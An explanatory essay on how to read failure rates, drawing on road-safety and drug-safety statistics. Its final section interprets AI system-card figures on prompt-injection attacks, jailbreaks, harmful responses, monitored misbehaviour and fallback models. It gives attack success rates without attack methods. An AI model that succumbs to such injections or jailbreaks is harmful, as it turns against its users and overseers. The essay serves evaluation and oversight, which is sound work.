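Over all 11 quarters, Autopilot's average advantage shrank from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters Autopilot did worse. Goodall also adjusted for drivers' ages, since Tesla owners are concentrated between 50 and 70, a relatively safe group. Matching the age mix of all American drivers raised the crash rates by about 11%, which matters mainly for comparisons with other cars.

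The 10% figure is fragile. Autopilot's remaining advantage would vanish if crashes were 2.33 times as common off freeways as on them, instead of 2.01. But Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint, and in the borrowed study these were slightly less common off freeways. Using that ratio would keep the advantage near its original size, but the ratio rests on only about nine crashes. The road shares are also weak, because they came from 28 cars, mostly around Boston, in an early 2018 study that predated the first of the crash reports they were used to adjust. Goodall's reanalysis is therefore better evidence that the 43% was unsupported than that the true figure was 10%.

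Tesla now reports highway and other driving separately. In Europe, Tesla's newer system, FSD (Supervised), had 12 collisions in 102.1 million km, according to EVWire, a trade news site. Manually driven Teslas had 627 in 1,295.7 million km, so their pooled rate was 4.1 times as high. Highways made up 64% of the FSD distance and 45% of the manual distance. Weighting the FSD rates by the manual mix reduces the ratio to about 3.1. This adjusted ratio is imprecise because only three of the FSD collisions happened on highways. Allowing for chance in those three alone, the manual rate on highways could be from under twice to about 25 times the FSD rate.

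Separating road types still leaves easier and harder miles within each type. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called the split a good start but noted that people may use FSD on the easier miles. It reportedly switches off in sun glare, for instance, when driving is riskier for anyone. A coding agent could likewise look more reliable than it is if its users gave it only simple jobs and did the difficult ones themselves.

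Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, adjusts the human benchmark rather than its own crash rate. In its March 2025 release notes, it introduced a method that weights human crash rates by where in each city its cars drive. This is indirect standardisation, and the benchmark excludes freeways. On Waymo's current figures, human drivers would have had about 1,023 crashes involving injury over the 271.3 million miles its cars drove to June 2026. Its cars had about 182, or 82% fewer.

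Time of day also matters. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that people do 1.5% of their driving between midnight and 4 a.m., when crash rates are two to six times the average, and that Waymo's cars do about four times that share. The underlying study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, found that human drivers would have 1.41 to 1.71 times their overall crash rate if they drove the same mix of places and times as Waymo's cars.

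Adjusting for road type reduced Tesla's advantage, while adjusting for place and time increases Waymo's. Companies have an interest in finding adjustments that favor them. Waymo partly addresses this concern by publishing its mileage for each area, so outsiders can redo the location adjustment. AI developers could likewise publish the number of tests and the amount of use for each pathway.

### What a clean record proves

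Waymo leaves cities with too few miles out of its charts. AI testers can also have too little data on a pathway, and this is easiest to overlook when the few tests they ran found no failures.

Suppose a model passes all *n* tests, and its true failure rate is *p*. If the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

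*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

When tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate depends on the number of tests. Any rate above the limit would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.03%. If only 40 of them covered computer use, the limit for computer use is 7.2%, and the 0.03% figure is almost no evidence about that pathway.

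Weighting pathways by real use brings the problem back into the overall figure. If computer use makes up 10% of real use, a failure rate of 7.2% there would add 0.72 percentage points to the standardised rate, 24 times the limit estimated from the pooled tests.

The same effect appears when there are failures to count. For independent tests, the variance of a standardised rate is

Σ *W*ᵢ² *r*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ) / *n*ᵢ

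so a pathway with a large weight and few tests dominates the uncertainty. Take the invented model from the start, with failure rates of 0.1%, 1% and 12% in chat, coding and computer use, and suppose real use divides 70:20:10. Its standardised rate is 1.47%, with a standard error of 0.33 points. The 100 computer-use tests supply about 95% of the variance, so another 10,000 chat tests would be nearly worthless. Survey statisticians would instead share out tests in proportion to *W*ᵢ√(*r*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ)), which here gives computer use about 4,400 of the 10,000 tests. The standard error would fall to about 0.07 points, although the bill would be higher.

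Some testers look for the prompts most likely to have failures that earlier runs missed. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses early results to decide which prompts to run again, since prompts with the same failure count after a few tries can have different true failure rates. This is a good way to find faults, but the extra runs are not a fair sample, so adding them to the denominator without reweighting would distort the rate.

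A pathway that nobody thought of has no tests, and the limits for known pathways don't cover it. Repeatedly sampling real sessions helps somewhat, because testers can then estimate the chance that the next session reveals a new kind of failure. A classic estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions, so six such kinds in 3,000 sessions would give 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit for this chance that remains valid no matter when testers stop sampling, but it applies only to the kind of use they sampled.

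### Repeated runs are not new tests

The limits above assume independent tests, and many test suites break that assumption by running each scenario several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of chance. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, the variance of the average is

(τ² + *q*/*N*) / *M*

where τ² measures how much the true rates differ between tasks, and *q* measures the luck of a single run. More runs reduce only the second term. More tasks reduce both.

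In a simulated example, an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each and succeeds in 48% of runs. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct standard error for estimating performance on tasks of this kind is 7.3 points, 2.93 times as large, so the 400 runs give about as much precision as 47 independent runs. Repeating the same tasks still makes the estimate for those 20 tasks more precise.

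Anthropic's new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Imagine a model that handled all 160 conversations properly. If they were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 1.9%. If each scenario either always or never trips a model up, there are really only 16 tests, and the limit is 17%. The usual correction for cases in between is

effective tests = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

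where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With ρ at one third, the 160 conversations count as 40, which brings the limit back to 7.2%. A clean record gives no way to estimate ρ, so testers have to take it from an earlier model that did fail.

### The worst of many pathways

A table with many pathways always has a worst one, even if they are all equally safe. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 2% on each of 20 pathways, and testers run 100 tests on each. The worst pathway will show about five failures on average, or 5%. If an engineer then makes a change that has no effect, that pathway's measured failure rate will still fall back to about 2% in the next round, and the engineer may conclude that the change worked.

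The remedy is to run fresh tests on the worst pathway and report only those results. Testers who can't do this should widen their confidence limits. To be 95% sure about all 20 pathways at once, they can divide the 5% error chance by 20, which raises the upper limit for 40 tests with no failures from 7.2% to 13.9%.

Small samples can also hide the worst pathway. A pathway with a true failure rate of 5% has a 13% chance of passing 40 tests in a row. The problem is worse for individual prompts, since *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that with one run per prompt, a single failure anywhere makes the worst prompt's measured pass rate zero. Its method instead estimates a range of plausible pass rates for each prompt and directs new runs to the prompts whose rates are most uncertain.

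### Partial pooling

Between keeping pathways apart and merging them, there is a compromise called partial pooling. A hierarchical model treats the pathways' true failure rates as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates from all of them together. It then pulls each pathway's rate towards the group average, and pulls hardest where there are few tests. In a simple version, the estimate for a pathway with *f* failures in *n* tests is

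(*f* + *m*μ) / (*n* + *m*)

where μ is the group average and *m* is the number of tests that the group's information is worth. If the pathways have similar rates, *m* is large. If they differ widely, it is small. Suppose μ is 2% and *m* is 100.

| Result | Raw rate | Partially pooled rate | Weight on the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 1.4% | 71% |
| 4 of 40 | 10% | 4.3% | 71% |
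| 100 of 2,000 | 5% | 4.9% | 5% |

The last column is a version of the pooling factor, which *Partial pooling predicts cross-validation reliability* (2026) defines as the share of a group's precision that comes from the prior. Here, the prior is the information from the other pathways. Partial pooling removes much of the false alarm that comes from picking out the worst of many pathways. It also prevents a pathway with no failures in 40 tests from being treated as having a failure rate of zero. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a study of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, fitted models with and without partial pooling across its five tasks and chose a pooled one because it better predicted results left out of the fit.

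Partial pooling can mislead when the pathways don't belong together. With the same μ and *m*, the invented model's 12 failures in 100 computer-use tests would become an estimate of 7%, only because chat and other easy pathways rarely fail, and there was no reason to expect computer use to resemble them. Partial pooling suits pathways that testers couldn't have ranked by risk beforehand, such as 20 languages or 30 similar office tasks. A pathway with known special risks should stay out of the group. Three pathways are also too few to estimate how much failure rates vary between pathways.

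Partial pooling also makes upper limits on failure rates look better. For a pathway with 0 failures in 40 tests, the 95% upper limit falls from 7.2% to about 3.4%, entirely because of data from the other pathways. A safety board should see both figures.

### When to stop splitting

Health agencies have fixed rules for withholding figures that rest on too little data. The NCHS, which publishes US health statistics, requires at least 30 people in the denominator, after correcting for clustering (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*). It also withholds a percentage if the 95% confidence interval is 30 points wide or more, or if the interval is between 5 and 30 points wide and wider than 130% of the percentage itself. Australia's health statistics agency, the AIHW, withholds an age-standardised rate if there are fewer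 than 20 events in total or fewer than 30 people in any age group (*Age standardisation*).

These rules are too lenient for AI safety, where the limit may be a 1% failure rate. One failure in 200 tests easily passes the American rule, but its interval runs from almost zero to about 2.8%, so a board still can't tell whether the model meets the limit. Withholding the estimate is also the wrong response when a pathway is dangerous. Readers of health statistics lose little when a table omits one small group, but a board needs to know that nobody has tested computer use properly.

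A better rule for AI tests is to split off a pathway if someone could act on it separately, by fixing it, restricting it or holding it back. Splitting should continue only while each part has enough independent tests that zero failures would show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below the acceptable limit. That takes about 3/*L* tests for a limit of *L*, or 299 for a limit of 1%. If a pathway deserves separate action but has too few tests, evaluators should report its counts and upper confidence limit on a separate line and run more tests, rather than merge it with a safer pathway to reach the required number.

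The invented model's 9,000 chat tests are enough for about 30 parts under this rule. Its 100 computer-use tests are too few to approve that pathway, but the 12 failures among them are reason enough to hold it back, since the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 6.4% to 20%. If the team split those tests evenly between two kinds of task and found six failures in each, both intervals would run from about 4.5% to 24%. The team could justify holding back both kinds of task, but couldn't tell whether one is several times as dangerous as the other.

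## How drug regulators report risk when exposure is uncertain

When a model passes every test, the upper limit on its failure rate is calculated from the known number of tests. Once the model is on sale, the developer learns of many failures through complaints, which don't show how often the model was used without failing. Drug regulators have the same problem. In Britain, anyone can report a suspected side effect to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) through its Yellow Card scheme. The MHRA can use these reports as a numerator, but it has to get the denominator from another source.

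What it can calculate depends on how much it knows about exposure.

| Measure | Calculation | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence | New cases divided by people exposed, or by their total time on the drug | Every case and the true exposure |
| Reporting rate | Reports divided by estimated doses or patient-years | Reports and an estimate of exposure |
| Disproportionality | How large a share of a drug's reports mention an event, compared with other drugs | Reports alone |

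### Why reports do not give an incidence

Most side effects go unreported. According to the MHRA's *Coronavirus vaccine* (2023), people sent in about 0.5 Yellow Cards per 1,000 doses of the two main Covid boosters used in autumn 2022. In clinical trials, the most common side effects, such as a sore arm, followed more than one in ten doses. So at most about one in 200 people with such a reaction could have sent in a card.

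That share varies, because the chance that someone reports an event depends on how severe it is, how new the drug is and how much media attention the drug has had (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025, *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*). An MHRA summary from late 2022, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), gave a reporting rate of 2 to 5 cards per 1,000 doses, several times the later figure. The later figure may be lower because the boosters caused fewer reactions or because people stopped bothering to report them.

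Comparisons between products are just as unreliable. The MHRA received 4,096 Yellow Card reports for 11.5 million doses of Pfizer's booster and 5,108 for 9.3 million doses of Moderna's, or 0.36 and 0.55 per 1,000 doses. Another 2,319 reports named no brand. If all of those concerned Pfizer's booster, the two rates would be nearly equal. The MHRA warns against using the reports to compare vaccines.

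Reports can also overstate a risk, because some people fall ill after a vaccination by coincidence and several people may report the same case. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a 2026 study of US reports, discarded 3.4 million of its initial 21.6 million records as duplicates.

For these reasons, *Current Challenges in Pharmacovigilance* (2001) recommends always using the term "reporting rate" and never "incidence". Senior safety staff from regulators and drug companies wrote the report for the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). They treat the reporting rate as a lower bound on the incidence, which is usually right but assumes that the drug caused most of the reported cases.

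### Estimating exposure from sales

Drug companies send regulators periodic safety reports on the medicines they sell. In its 1996 guideline, the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) asked companies to estimate how many patients had used the drug and to explain their method. The estimate had to match the period of the safety data as closely as possible, with a breakdown by age and sex where that helped. In its 2012 revision, E2C(R2), ICH still asks for the estimate and the method.

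Companies usually start from sales. CIOMS gives this formula:

treatment-months = (packages sold × tablets per package) / (tablets per day × 30.4)

where 30.4 is the average number of days in a month. In its worked example, doctors reported 12 liver injuries while a company sold 144,000 packages of 20 tablets. Patients took an average of 1.4 tablets a day, so the sales correspond to 67,669 treatment-months, and the reporting rate is 18 per 100,000 treatment-months.

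A patient might read that as a risk of 18 in 100,000, which would be true only if everyone took the drug for a month. CIOMS estimates the average length of treatment by dividing the length of a prescription by the share that are first prescriptions. If each prescription lasts 31 days and 12% are first prescriptions, the average treatment lasts 258 days, or about eight and a half months. The same sales would then represent about 8,000 patients, and the reporting rate would be 150 per 100,000 patients.

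Months on a drug, like flight hours, are a fair denominator only if each carries a similar risk. Some allergic reactions appear within two weeks, whereas a drug-induced cancer can take years to appear. If most patients stop after a month, their treatment-months add to the denominator for cancer even though they were hardly at risk of it. CIOMS advises leaving out exposure that is too short or too low to cause the event, while still reporting the total exposure and explaining the exclusion.

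Sales figures are also an imperfect measure of how much of a drug patients take. Pharmacies stock up when a drug is launched, and patients don't take every tablet they buy. Sales data also arrive late. One company's safety report for the year to October 2000 used only nine months of sales. If sales were steady, dividing a year's cases by nine months' exposure would overstate the rate by a third.

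In a 1998 survey of 19 companies, only a fifth thought marketing data were complete and accurate enough to estimate exposure. CIOMS nevertheless concluded that an estimate of the right order of magnitude is normally enough for a periodic report. This is sensible because an error of a third in the denominator matters little when most of the cases may be missing from the numerator.

A good exposure estimate also lets regulators check whether the reported cases could be coincidence. They multiply the normal rate of an illness by the total time people were at risk, and compare the result with the number of reports. If an illness normally affects 10 people per million each year, and a regulator follows 10 million vaccinated people for 28 days each, it should expect about eight cases even if the vaccine is harmless. Kant, van Hunsel and van Puijenbroek (2022), in *Numbers of spontaneous reports*,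 point out that a count only close to the expected number can still support a suspicion of harm, because some cases will have gone unreported.

### Comparing reports with other reports

When exposure is unknown, analysts can use the other reports in the database as a substitute. One common method, the reporting odds ratio (ROR), starts from a two-by-two table, here filled with invented numbers.

| | Liver failure | Other events |
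|---|---|---|
| Drug A | *a* = 10 | *b* = 90 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 100 | *d* = 9,900 |

ROR = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*) = *ad* / *bc*

For drug A this is (10 × 9,900) / (90 × 100) = 11, so the odds that a report mentions liver failure are 11 times as high for drug A as for other drugs. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.6 to 22. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives a common rule for flagging a result, which requires the interval's lower limit to be above 1 and at least three reports. Drug A easily meets both conditions, so an expert should read the ten reports.

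The ratio does not measure how often drug A causes liver failure, because the formula leaves out the number of people who took it. Suppose drug B also has 10 reports of liver failure but 990 reports of other events. Against the same comparison group, its ROR is exactly 1. If a million people took drug A and 10,000 took drug B, there are 10 liver failure reports per million users for A and 1,000 per million for B. Drug B's reporting rate is 100 times higher, yet only drug A raises an alarm, because B's many reports of other events reduce the share that involve liver failure.

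Pooling reports from different groups of patients can also mislead. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues searched VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of almost 40 million reports, and compared the number of reports for various drug-event pairs with the number expected by chance. Insulin appeared with stroke in 167 reports, against 114 expected. But people take insulin for diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, the association reversed, with 81 reports against 166 expected.

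Pooling can also hide a signal. The antibiotic ceftriaxone had fewer hepatitis reports than expected overall (297 against 350), but more than twice as many as expected among patients over 85 (31 against 13). Publicity can create a false signal. Up to 1998, VigiBase held one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1999, after a fraudulent paper claimed a link, it received 42, when fewer than one would have been expected by chance.

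Researchers often overlook these limits. According to *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024), more than two thirds of authors misread or overstated the findings of their published analyses. Some use reports to estimate incidence or rank drugs by safety, a habit critics call "pharmacovigilance syndrome". In response, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues produced READUS-PV, a guideline with 32 recommendations, including to state clearly that disproportionality alone can neither prove causation nor measure incidence.

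Researchers can cite a reporting checklist without understanding it. *Updated insights into adverse events associated with mepolizumab*, a study of an asthma drug, cites the READUS-PV guideline but then says it compared "incidence rates" from US reports, even though those reports don't show how many patients took the drug. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, a 2025 commentary, calls the guideline's practical value speculative until someone tests it on real analyses.

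### Blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

In spring 2021, British regulators had to act on a rising reporting rate for a rare combination of blood clots and low platelets after the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine. By 24 March the MHRA had 30 reports from 18.1 million doses, or 1.7 per million (Specialist Pharmacy Service, *MHRA reports latest Yellow Card reporting data on blood clots*). A week later it had 79 from 20.2 million, or about 4 per million (Public Health England, *COVID 19 AZ vaccine and blood clots factsheet*). By 14 April there were 168 cases, and the rate was 7.9 per million (Specialist Pharmacy Service, *Coronavirus vaccine*).

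The vaccine had not become more dangerous. Between the last two dates the count rose by 89, while doses rose by only about 1.1 million. Dividing one by the other gives roughly 80 clots per million doses, which is badly wrong. The MHRA's *Freedom of Information request on thromboembolic events with concurrent thrombocytopenia* (2021) explains why. The clots usually appeared 4 to 10 days after vaccination, many doctors reported cases late, and follow-up questions revealed that some earlier reports also fitted the description. Kant and colleagues add that media attention made doctors more likely to report.

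The rate was 10.9 per million first doses by 5 May and 14.9 by 11 August, according to the Public Health Agency's *Blood clotting following COVID-19 vaccination* (2021) for the August figure. Both figures count cases with an unknown dose number as first doses. When the UK first changed its advice, on 7 April, the known rate was about a quarter of the August rate.

The advice changed because both the harm and the benefit depended on age. Younger adults seemed more likely to get the clots and were much less likely to become seriously ill with Covid. The evidence on clots was thin. At the press conference on 7 April, the MHRA's chief executive reported that 19 of the 79 patients had died, three of them under 30 (Rev, 2021).

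The Winton Centre's *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) describes how statisticians at Cambridge compared the risk of needing intensive care for Covid with the risk of blood clots from the vaccine. They estimated how many people of each age would catch Covid over 16 weeks and need intensive care, and assumed that the vaccine would prevent 80% of those admissions. They then smoothed the MHRA's clot cases, grouped in five-year age bands, with a regression in which each extra year of age multiplies the clot rate by the same factor. Like partial pooling, this made the rates for small groups more stable, but it would also have blurred any sudden jump at a particular age.

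Full Fact's *What’s going on with the AstraZeneca vaccine?* reports a comparison of the vaccine's harms and benefits for people aged 20 to 29. At the infection rate of March 2021, about 2 new infections per 10,000 people a day, vaccinating 100,000 of them would cause about 1.1 clots and prevent 0.8 intensive-care admissions. That clot rate, 11 per million, was nearly three times the overall rate at the time. The comparison left out other benefits, such as avoiding long Covid, and depended heavily on the infection rate. At February's rate, three times as high, the benefit would have been about twice the harm.

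JCVI (2021), the committee that advises the UK government on vaccination, stressed that the rates by age were highly uncertain. It still recommended that healthy adults under 30 have a different vaccine if one was available. For everyone else, it judged that the benefits far outweighed the risk.

A month later the committee extended this preference to people aged 30 to 39. Al Jazeera's *UK to offer under-40s alternative to AstraZeneca vaccine* gives the MHRA's rate for that group as 17.4 per million, compared with 10.5 overall. That is 1.7 times the average, which would not have justified the change by itself. JCVI's *Use of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 (AZD1222) vaccine* (2021) made the advice conditional on low infection levels, a supply of other vaccines and no serious delay to the programme. If any of these conditions worsened, it advised people in their thirties to take whichever authorised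 vaccine they could get.

Splitting the rate by dose also mattered, because second doses would have diluted a pooled rate, as extra chat tests did for the invented model. By early August the MHRA had 412 reports from 24.8 million first doses and 23.9 million second doses, or 8.5 per million doses overall. The separate rates were 14.9 per million for first doses and 1.8 for second doses. The second-dose rate also describes a selected group, since people who had suffered a clot after the first dose were unlikely to get a second.

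Measuring the incidence properly requires records that cover people whether or not anyone filed a report. The University of Bristol's *New study of 46-million adults in England confirms blood clot risk* describes research that used such records. The research took longer than counting Yellow Cards, and the committee could not wait for the results.

### Brain infection with natalizumab

The first decision about natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, applied equally to every patient. Sales stopped in the United States in February 2005, three months after approval, because two patients in a trial had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a severe viral infection of the brain. Researchers then found a third case. A review of earlier patients found no more cases, and the drug returned in June 2006 with restricted distribution and a plan for monitoring patients.

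The number of reports alone was a poor guide to the risk. In *Drug-Induced Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, Vermeer, Straus and colleagues (2015) compared reports of PML in a European database, 375 for natalizumab and 287 for rituximab, a drug for lymphoma and arthritis. The first report for rituximab arrived in December 2004, after an estimated 540,000 patients had taken it. Doctors may have blamed earlier cases on the lymphoma or the chemotherapy. After a warning letter went to American doctors in September 2008, reports rose to 11.3 a month for about seven weeks, then settled at 4.3. Reports did not rise in proportion to use for either drug, so the totals can't show which is more dangerous.

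Better exposure data made it possible to estimate natalizumab's risk separately for different groups of patients. Bloomgren and colleagues (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2012) counted 212 confirmed cases of PML among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. They then estimated the risk based on whether patients had antibodies to the virus that causes PML, whether they had previously taken immunosuppressants, and how long they had taken natalizumab. For patients without antibodies, the estimate was 0.09 per 1,000 or less. For patients with antibodies, earlier immunosuppressant use and 25 to 48 months of treatment, it was 11.1 per 1,000, more than 100 times as high.

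In January 2012 the FDA added antibody status to the risk factors on the drug's label. Neurologists could then test patients for the antibodies before treatment and, if the test was positive, review the decision to treat after two years. The average risk of 2.1 per 1,000 was a poor estimate for almost every individual patient.

The split worked because a doctor could find out all three factors in advance. It also relied on estimates of how many treated patients were in each group, including the many who never developed PML. Even a perfect set of PML reports could not have supplied those estimates.

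### AI incident reports without denominators

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports, many from the press, of harm from AI systems. Developers also receive complaints through their own products. Both sources have the same weaknesses as Yellow Card reports, including duplicates, missing details and surges after publicity. Even if it is safer, a popular product will probably collect more reports than an obscure one.

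Two invented assistants show how much the missing exposure matters.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of dangerous medical advice | 40 | 10 |
| All conversations | 2 billion | 100 million |
| Reports per million conversations | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Medical conversations | 20 million | 20 million |
| Reports per million medical conversations | 2 | 0.5 |

Assistant A looks worse by number of reports, better by reports per conversation, and worse again by reports per medical conversation. The last rate is the most relevant to a patient, but only the developers can supply the number of medical conversations needed to calculate it.

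AI developers could report exposure in a periodic statement modelled on the drug companies' reports. For each model version and pathway, the statement would give the number of conversations or agent tasks in the same period as the incident reports, and explain how the developer counted them. For a particular harm, it would add the most relevant exposure, such as the number of medical conversations or of tasks in which an agent could delete files. It would also give the number of incident reports before and after removing duplicates, and how many the developer had confirmed. A company worried about revealing trade secrets could round its usage figures heavily, since even an order of magnitude would be much better than no figure.

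Unlike most drug regulators, developers that keep logs can estimate how many failures go unreported. Suppose reviewers read 200,000 randomly chosen medical conversations from Assistant A and find 20 failures, or 100 per million. Users reported 2 per million, so about one failure in 50 led to a report. If a similar audit of Assistant B also found 100 per million, the two would be about equally safe, and A's users would be four times as likely to report a failure. With only 20 failures in the sample, A's true rate could be from about 60 to 150 per million.

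An audit of that size would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. Reports are still the best chance of discovering such failures, just as they revealed the vaccine's rare clots. Some exposure will stay unknown because people can run downloadable models on their own computers without the developer having a record. User reports are nearly useless for measuring deliberate misuse, since someone who has persuaded a model to help with a crime has strong reason not to report it.

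## Reading the failure rates in system cards

Outsiders' evidence about deliberate misuse comes mainly from attacks that testers stage before release, and developers publish many of the results in system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out within days of each other in September. Both companies released successor models with new cards in November.

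Some statements in these cards have no denominator. Under known limitations, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* states that the company is continually working to improve jailbreak resistance and has recently strengthened its safeguards against severe risks. A buyer can't tell from this passage how often jailbreaks succeed. For more on limitations, it refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3.6 Flash.

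The table sets this statement beside eight measures from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Measure | What counts as a failure | Denominator | How the developer splits it | What a real-use rate would also need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: prompt-injection benchmark | An attack that succeeds within 15 attempts | Attack targets | Computer use, coding, tool use | Share of use on each, and how often attacks occur |
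| Anthropic: harmful requests | A harmful response | Single test prompts | 16 policy areas; bare API and claude.ai | Mix of harmful requests |
| Anthropic: child safety | A harmful response or badly handled conversation | Prompts or conversations | Single-turn and multi-turn | How often people persist |
| Anthropic: monitoring | Misbehaviour that the monitoring finds | Monitored completions | One overall figure | Share of completions that gave a chance to misbehave |
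| OpenAI: challenging prompts | An unsafe response | Hard requests | Separate tests for under-18s and agents | How common such requests are |
| OpenAI: prompt injection | A successful attack | Queries | Average over queries | Attacks per task |
| OpenAI: jailbreaks | A success anywhere in the attacker's budget | Whole budgets of attempts | Static and multi-turn attacks | Budgets of real attackers |
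| OpenAI: simulated coding | A flag for more severe misbehaviour | More than 54,000 internal tasks | By severity | Mix of customers' tasks |
| Google DeepMind: jailbreak resistance | Described in words | None in that statement | None in that statement | A rate to begin with |

A reader also needs to know how uncertain each figure is and which safeguards were running. Anthropic gives margins of error for its harmful-request rates, which it measured without the extra safeguards it uses in production. It published the results of its adaptive coding attacks with and without probes.

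Raw counts are just as useful as a margin of error, because readers can calculate the interval from them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an exercise from Anthropic's November card in which 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished a virus-related task within 16 hours without the model. That share is 81%, with a 95% interval from 54% to 96%, so the percentage alone would have looked much more certain than it was.

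### One benchmark on three surfaces

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on an external prompt-injection benchmark. The overall attack success rate was 1.0% after 15 attempts. Anthropic also reports the rate by surface, or how the agent acts on the world: 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use.

The split lets a reader work out roughly how the benchmark weighted the surfaces. Let *c* be the weight on computer use and *k* the weight on coding. If these three surfaces make up the whole benchmark, then

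4.1*c* + 0.3*k* = 1.0

Computer use must therefore have had between 18% of the weight (if coding had all the rest) and 24% (if tool use did). With equal weights, the average would have been 1.5%.

A company that uses the model only to operate desktops should ignore the 1.0% and plan around the 4.1%. A company whose agents spend 95% of their time on code and 5% on computer use would get 0.49% from the same results. Either company could quote Anthropic's overall figure accurately in a procurement document, but it would misstate the failure rate that company should expect. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the breakdown that shows this.

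The 0.0% for tool use needs more caution. Rounding could turn any rate below 0.05% into 0.0%, and even zero failures in 300 tests would put the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 1%, the same as the overall rate.

Fable 5.1 has a coding failure rate of 0.3% on this benchmark and 78% on the adaptive coding test. Opus 5 scored 4.8% on the benchmark but did better than Fable 5.1 on the adaptive test. The 78% is the share of scenarios breached when Fable 5.1 was tested without probes, where 200 attempts per scenario were enough to breach 31 of 40.

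Extra attempts explain very little of that difference. If every attempt on a given target has a fixed chance of success, a rate of 0.3% after 15 attempts can rise to at most

1 − 0.997^(200/15) ≈ 3.9%

after 200 attempts. The rest must come from stronger attacks, more vulnerable scenarios or different safeguards. An attacker that learns from its failures also breaks the assumption of a fixed chance, which is the main reason for using one.

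Both rankings of the two Claude models are useful, even though they differ. An external benchmark is the better starting point for a buyer comparing suppliers, because it gives different developers' models the same test. The adaptive result is closer to the threat facing a company that expects someone to study its coding agent and keep trying. But the attacker in that test had trained on earlier Claude models, and its methods may happen to work better on one newer model than on another. A small gap between two models could reflect that as much as any general weakness.

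### Averages over policy areas and turns

On the bare API, Fable 5.1's overall failure rate on harmful requests was 1.67 percentage points higher than Opus 5's. Most of the difference came from illegal drugs, one of the 16 policy areas.

If the 16 areas are weighted equally, a 16-point rise in one area's failure rate raises the overall rate by only one point. For drugs to account for more than half of the 1.67-point rise, the failure rate in that area must have risen by at least 13 points. A board that saw only the overall figures might conclude that the new model was slightly worse at everything and ask for general retraining, when the problem was mostly one kind of answer.

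Splitting the failure rates by area also lets a reviewer take severity into account. The same increase in failures on questions about building weapons would deserve a very different response.

The gap is larger for child safety, where the two rates use different units. On the bare API, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single requests but handled 84% of multi-turn conversations appropriately. The failure rates are 0.10% per request and 16% per conversation, a ratio of 160.

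More turns alone would not produce such a gap. If each turn carried an independent 0.10% risk, a conversation would need about 174 turns to reach a 16% chance of at least one failure. The multi-turn tests must therefore be harder for some reason other than length, probably because a single prompt has to reveal its purpose at once.

Pooling single prompts with conversations would hide how often the conversations fail. With 10,000 single prompts and 100 conversations, failure rates of 0.1% and 16% would produce 10 and 16 failures, for a pooled rate of 0.26%. Conley and Chang warn against relying on single-turn attack success rates for another reason, citing meta-analyses that link such scores to models' growing capability rather than to progress in safety.

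The precision of the 84% figure depends on the number of conversations. If it came from 42 successes in 50, the 95% interval would be 71% to 93%. If it came from 420 in 500, the interval would be about 80.5% to 87%. Both intervals are far below 99.90%, so the conclusion that long conversations are the weaker pathway holds at either sample size. But a claim that the next model had improved to 88% would depend on how many conversations were tested.

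### When another model gives the answer

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. When these detect a risky request, they can pass it to an older or weaker fallback model to answer. A failure rate published for Fable may therefore include the fallback model's failures.

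A fallback model answered in 23% of benchmark runs for Fable 5.1. When Anthropic launched the previous version in June, it expected an average of under 5% of sessions to include queries sent to Claude Opus 4.8. The two figures cover different models, and one counts runs while the other counts sessions. A session can contain dozens of queries of which only one goes to the fallback, and benchmark tasks are more likely than everyday ones to involve security. The figures therefore don't show that fallbacks became four times as common.

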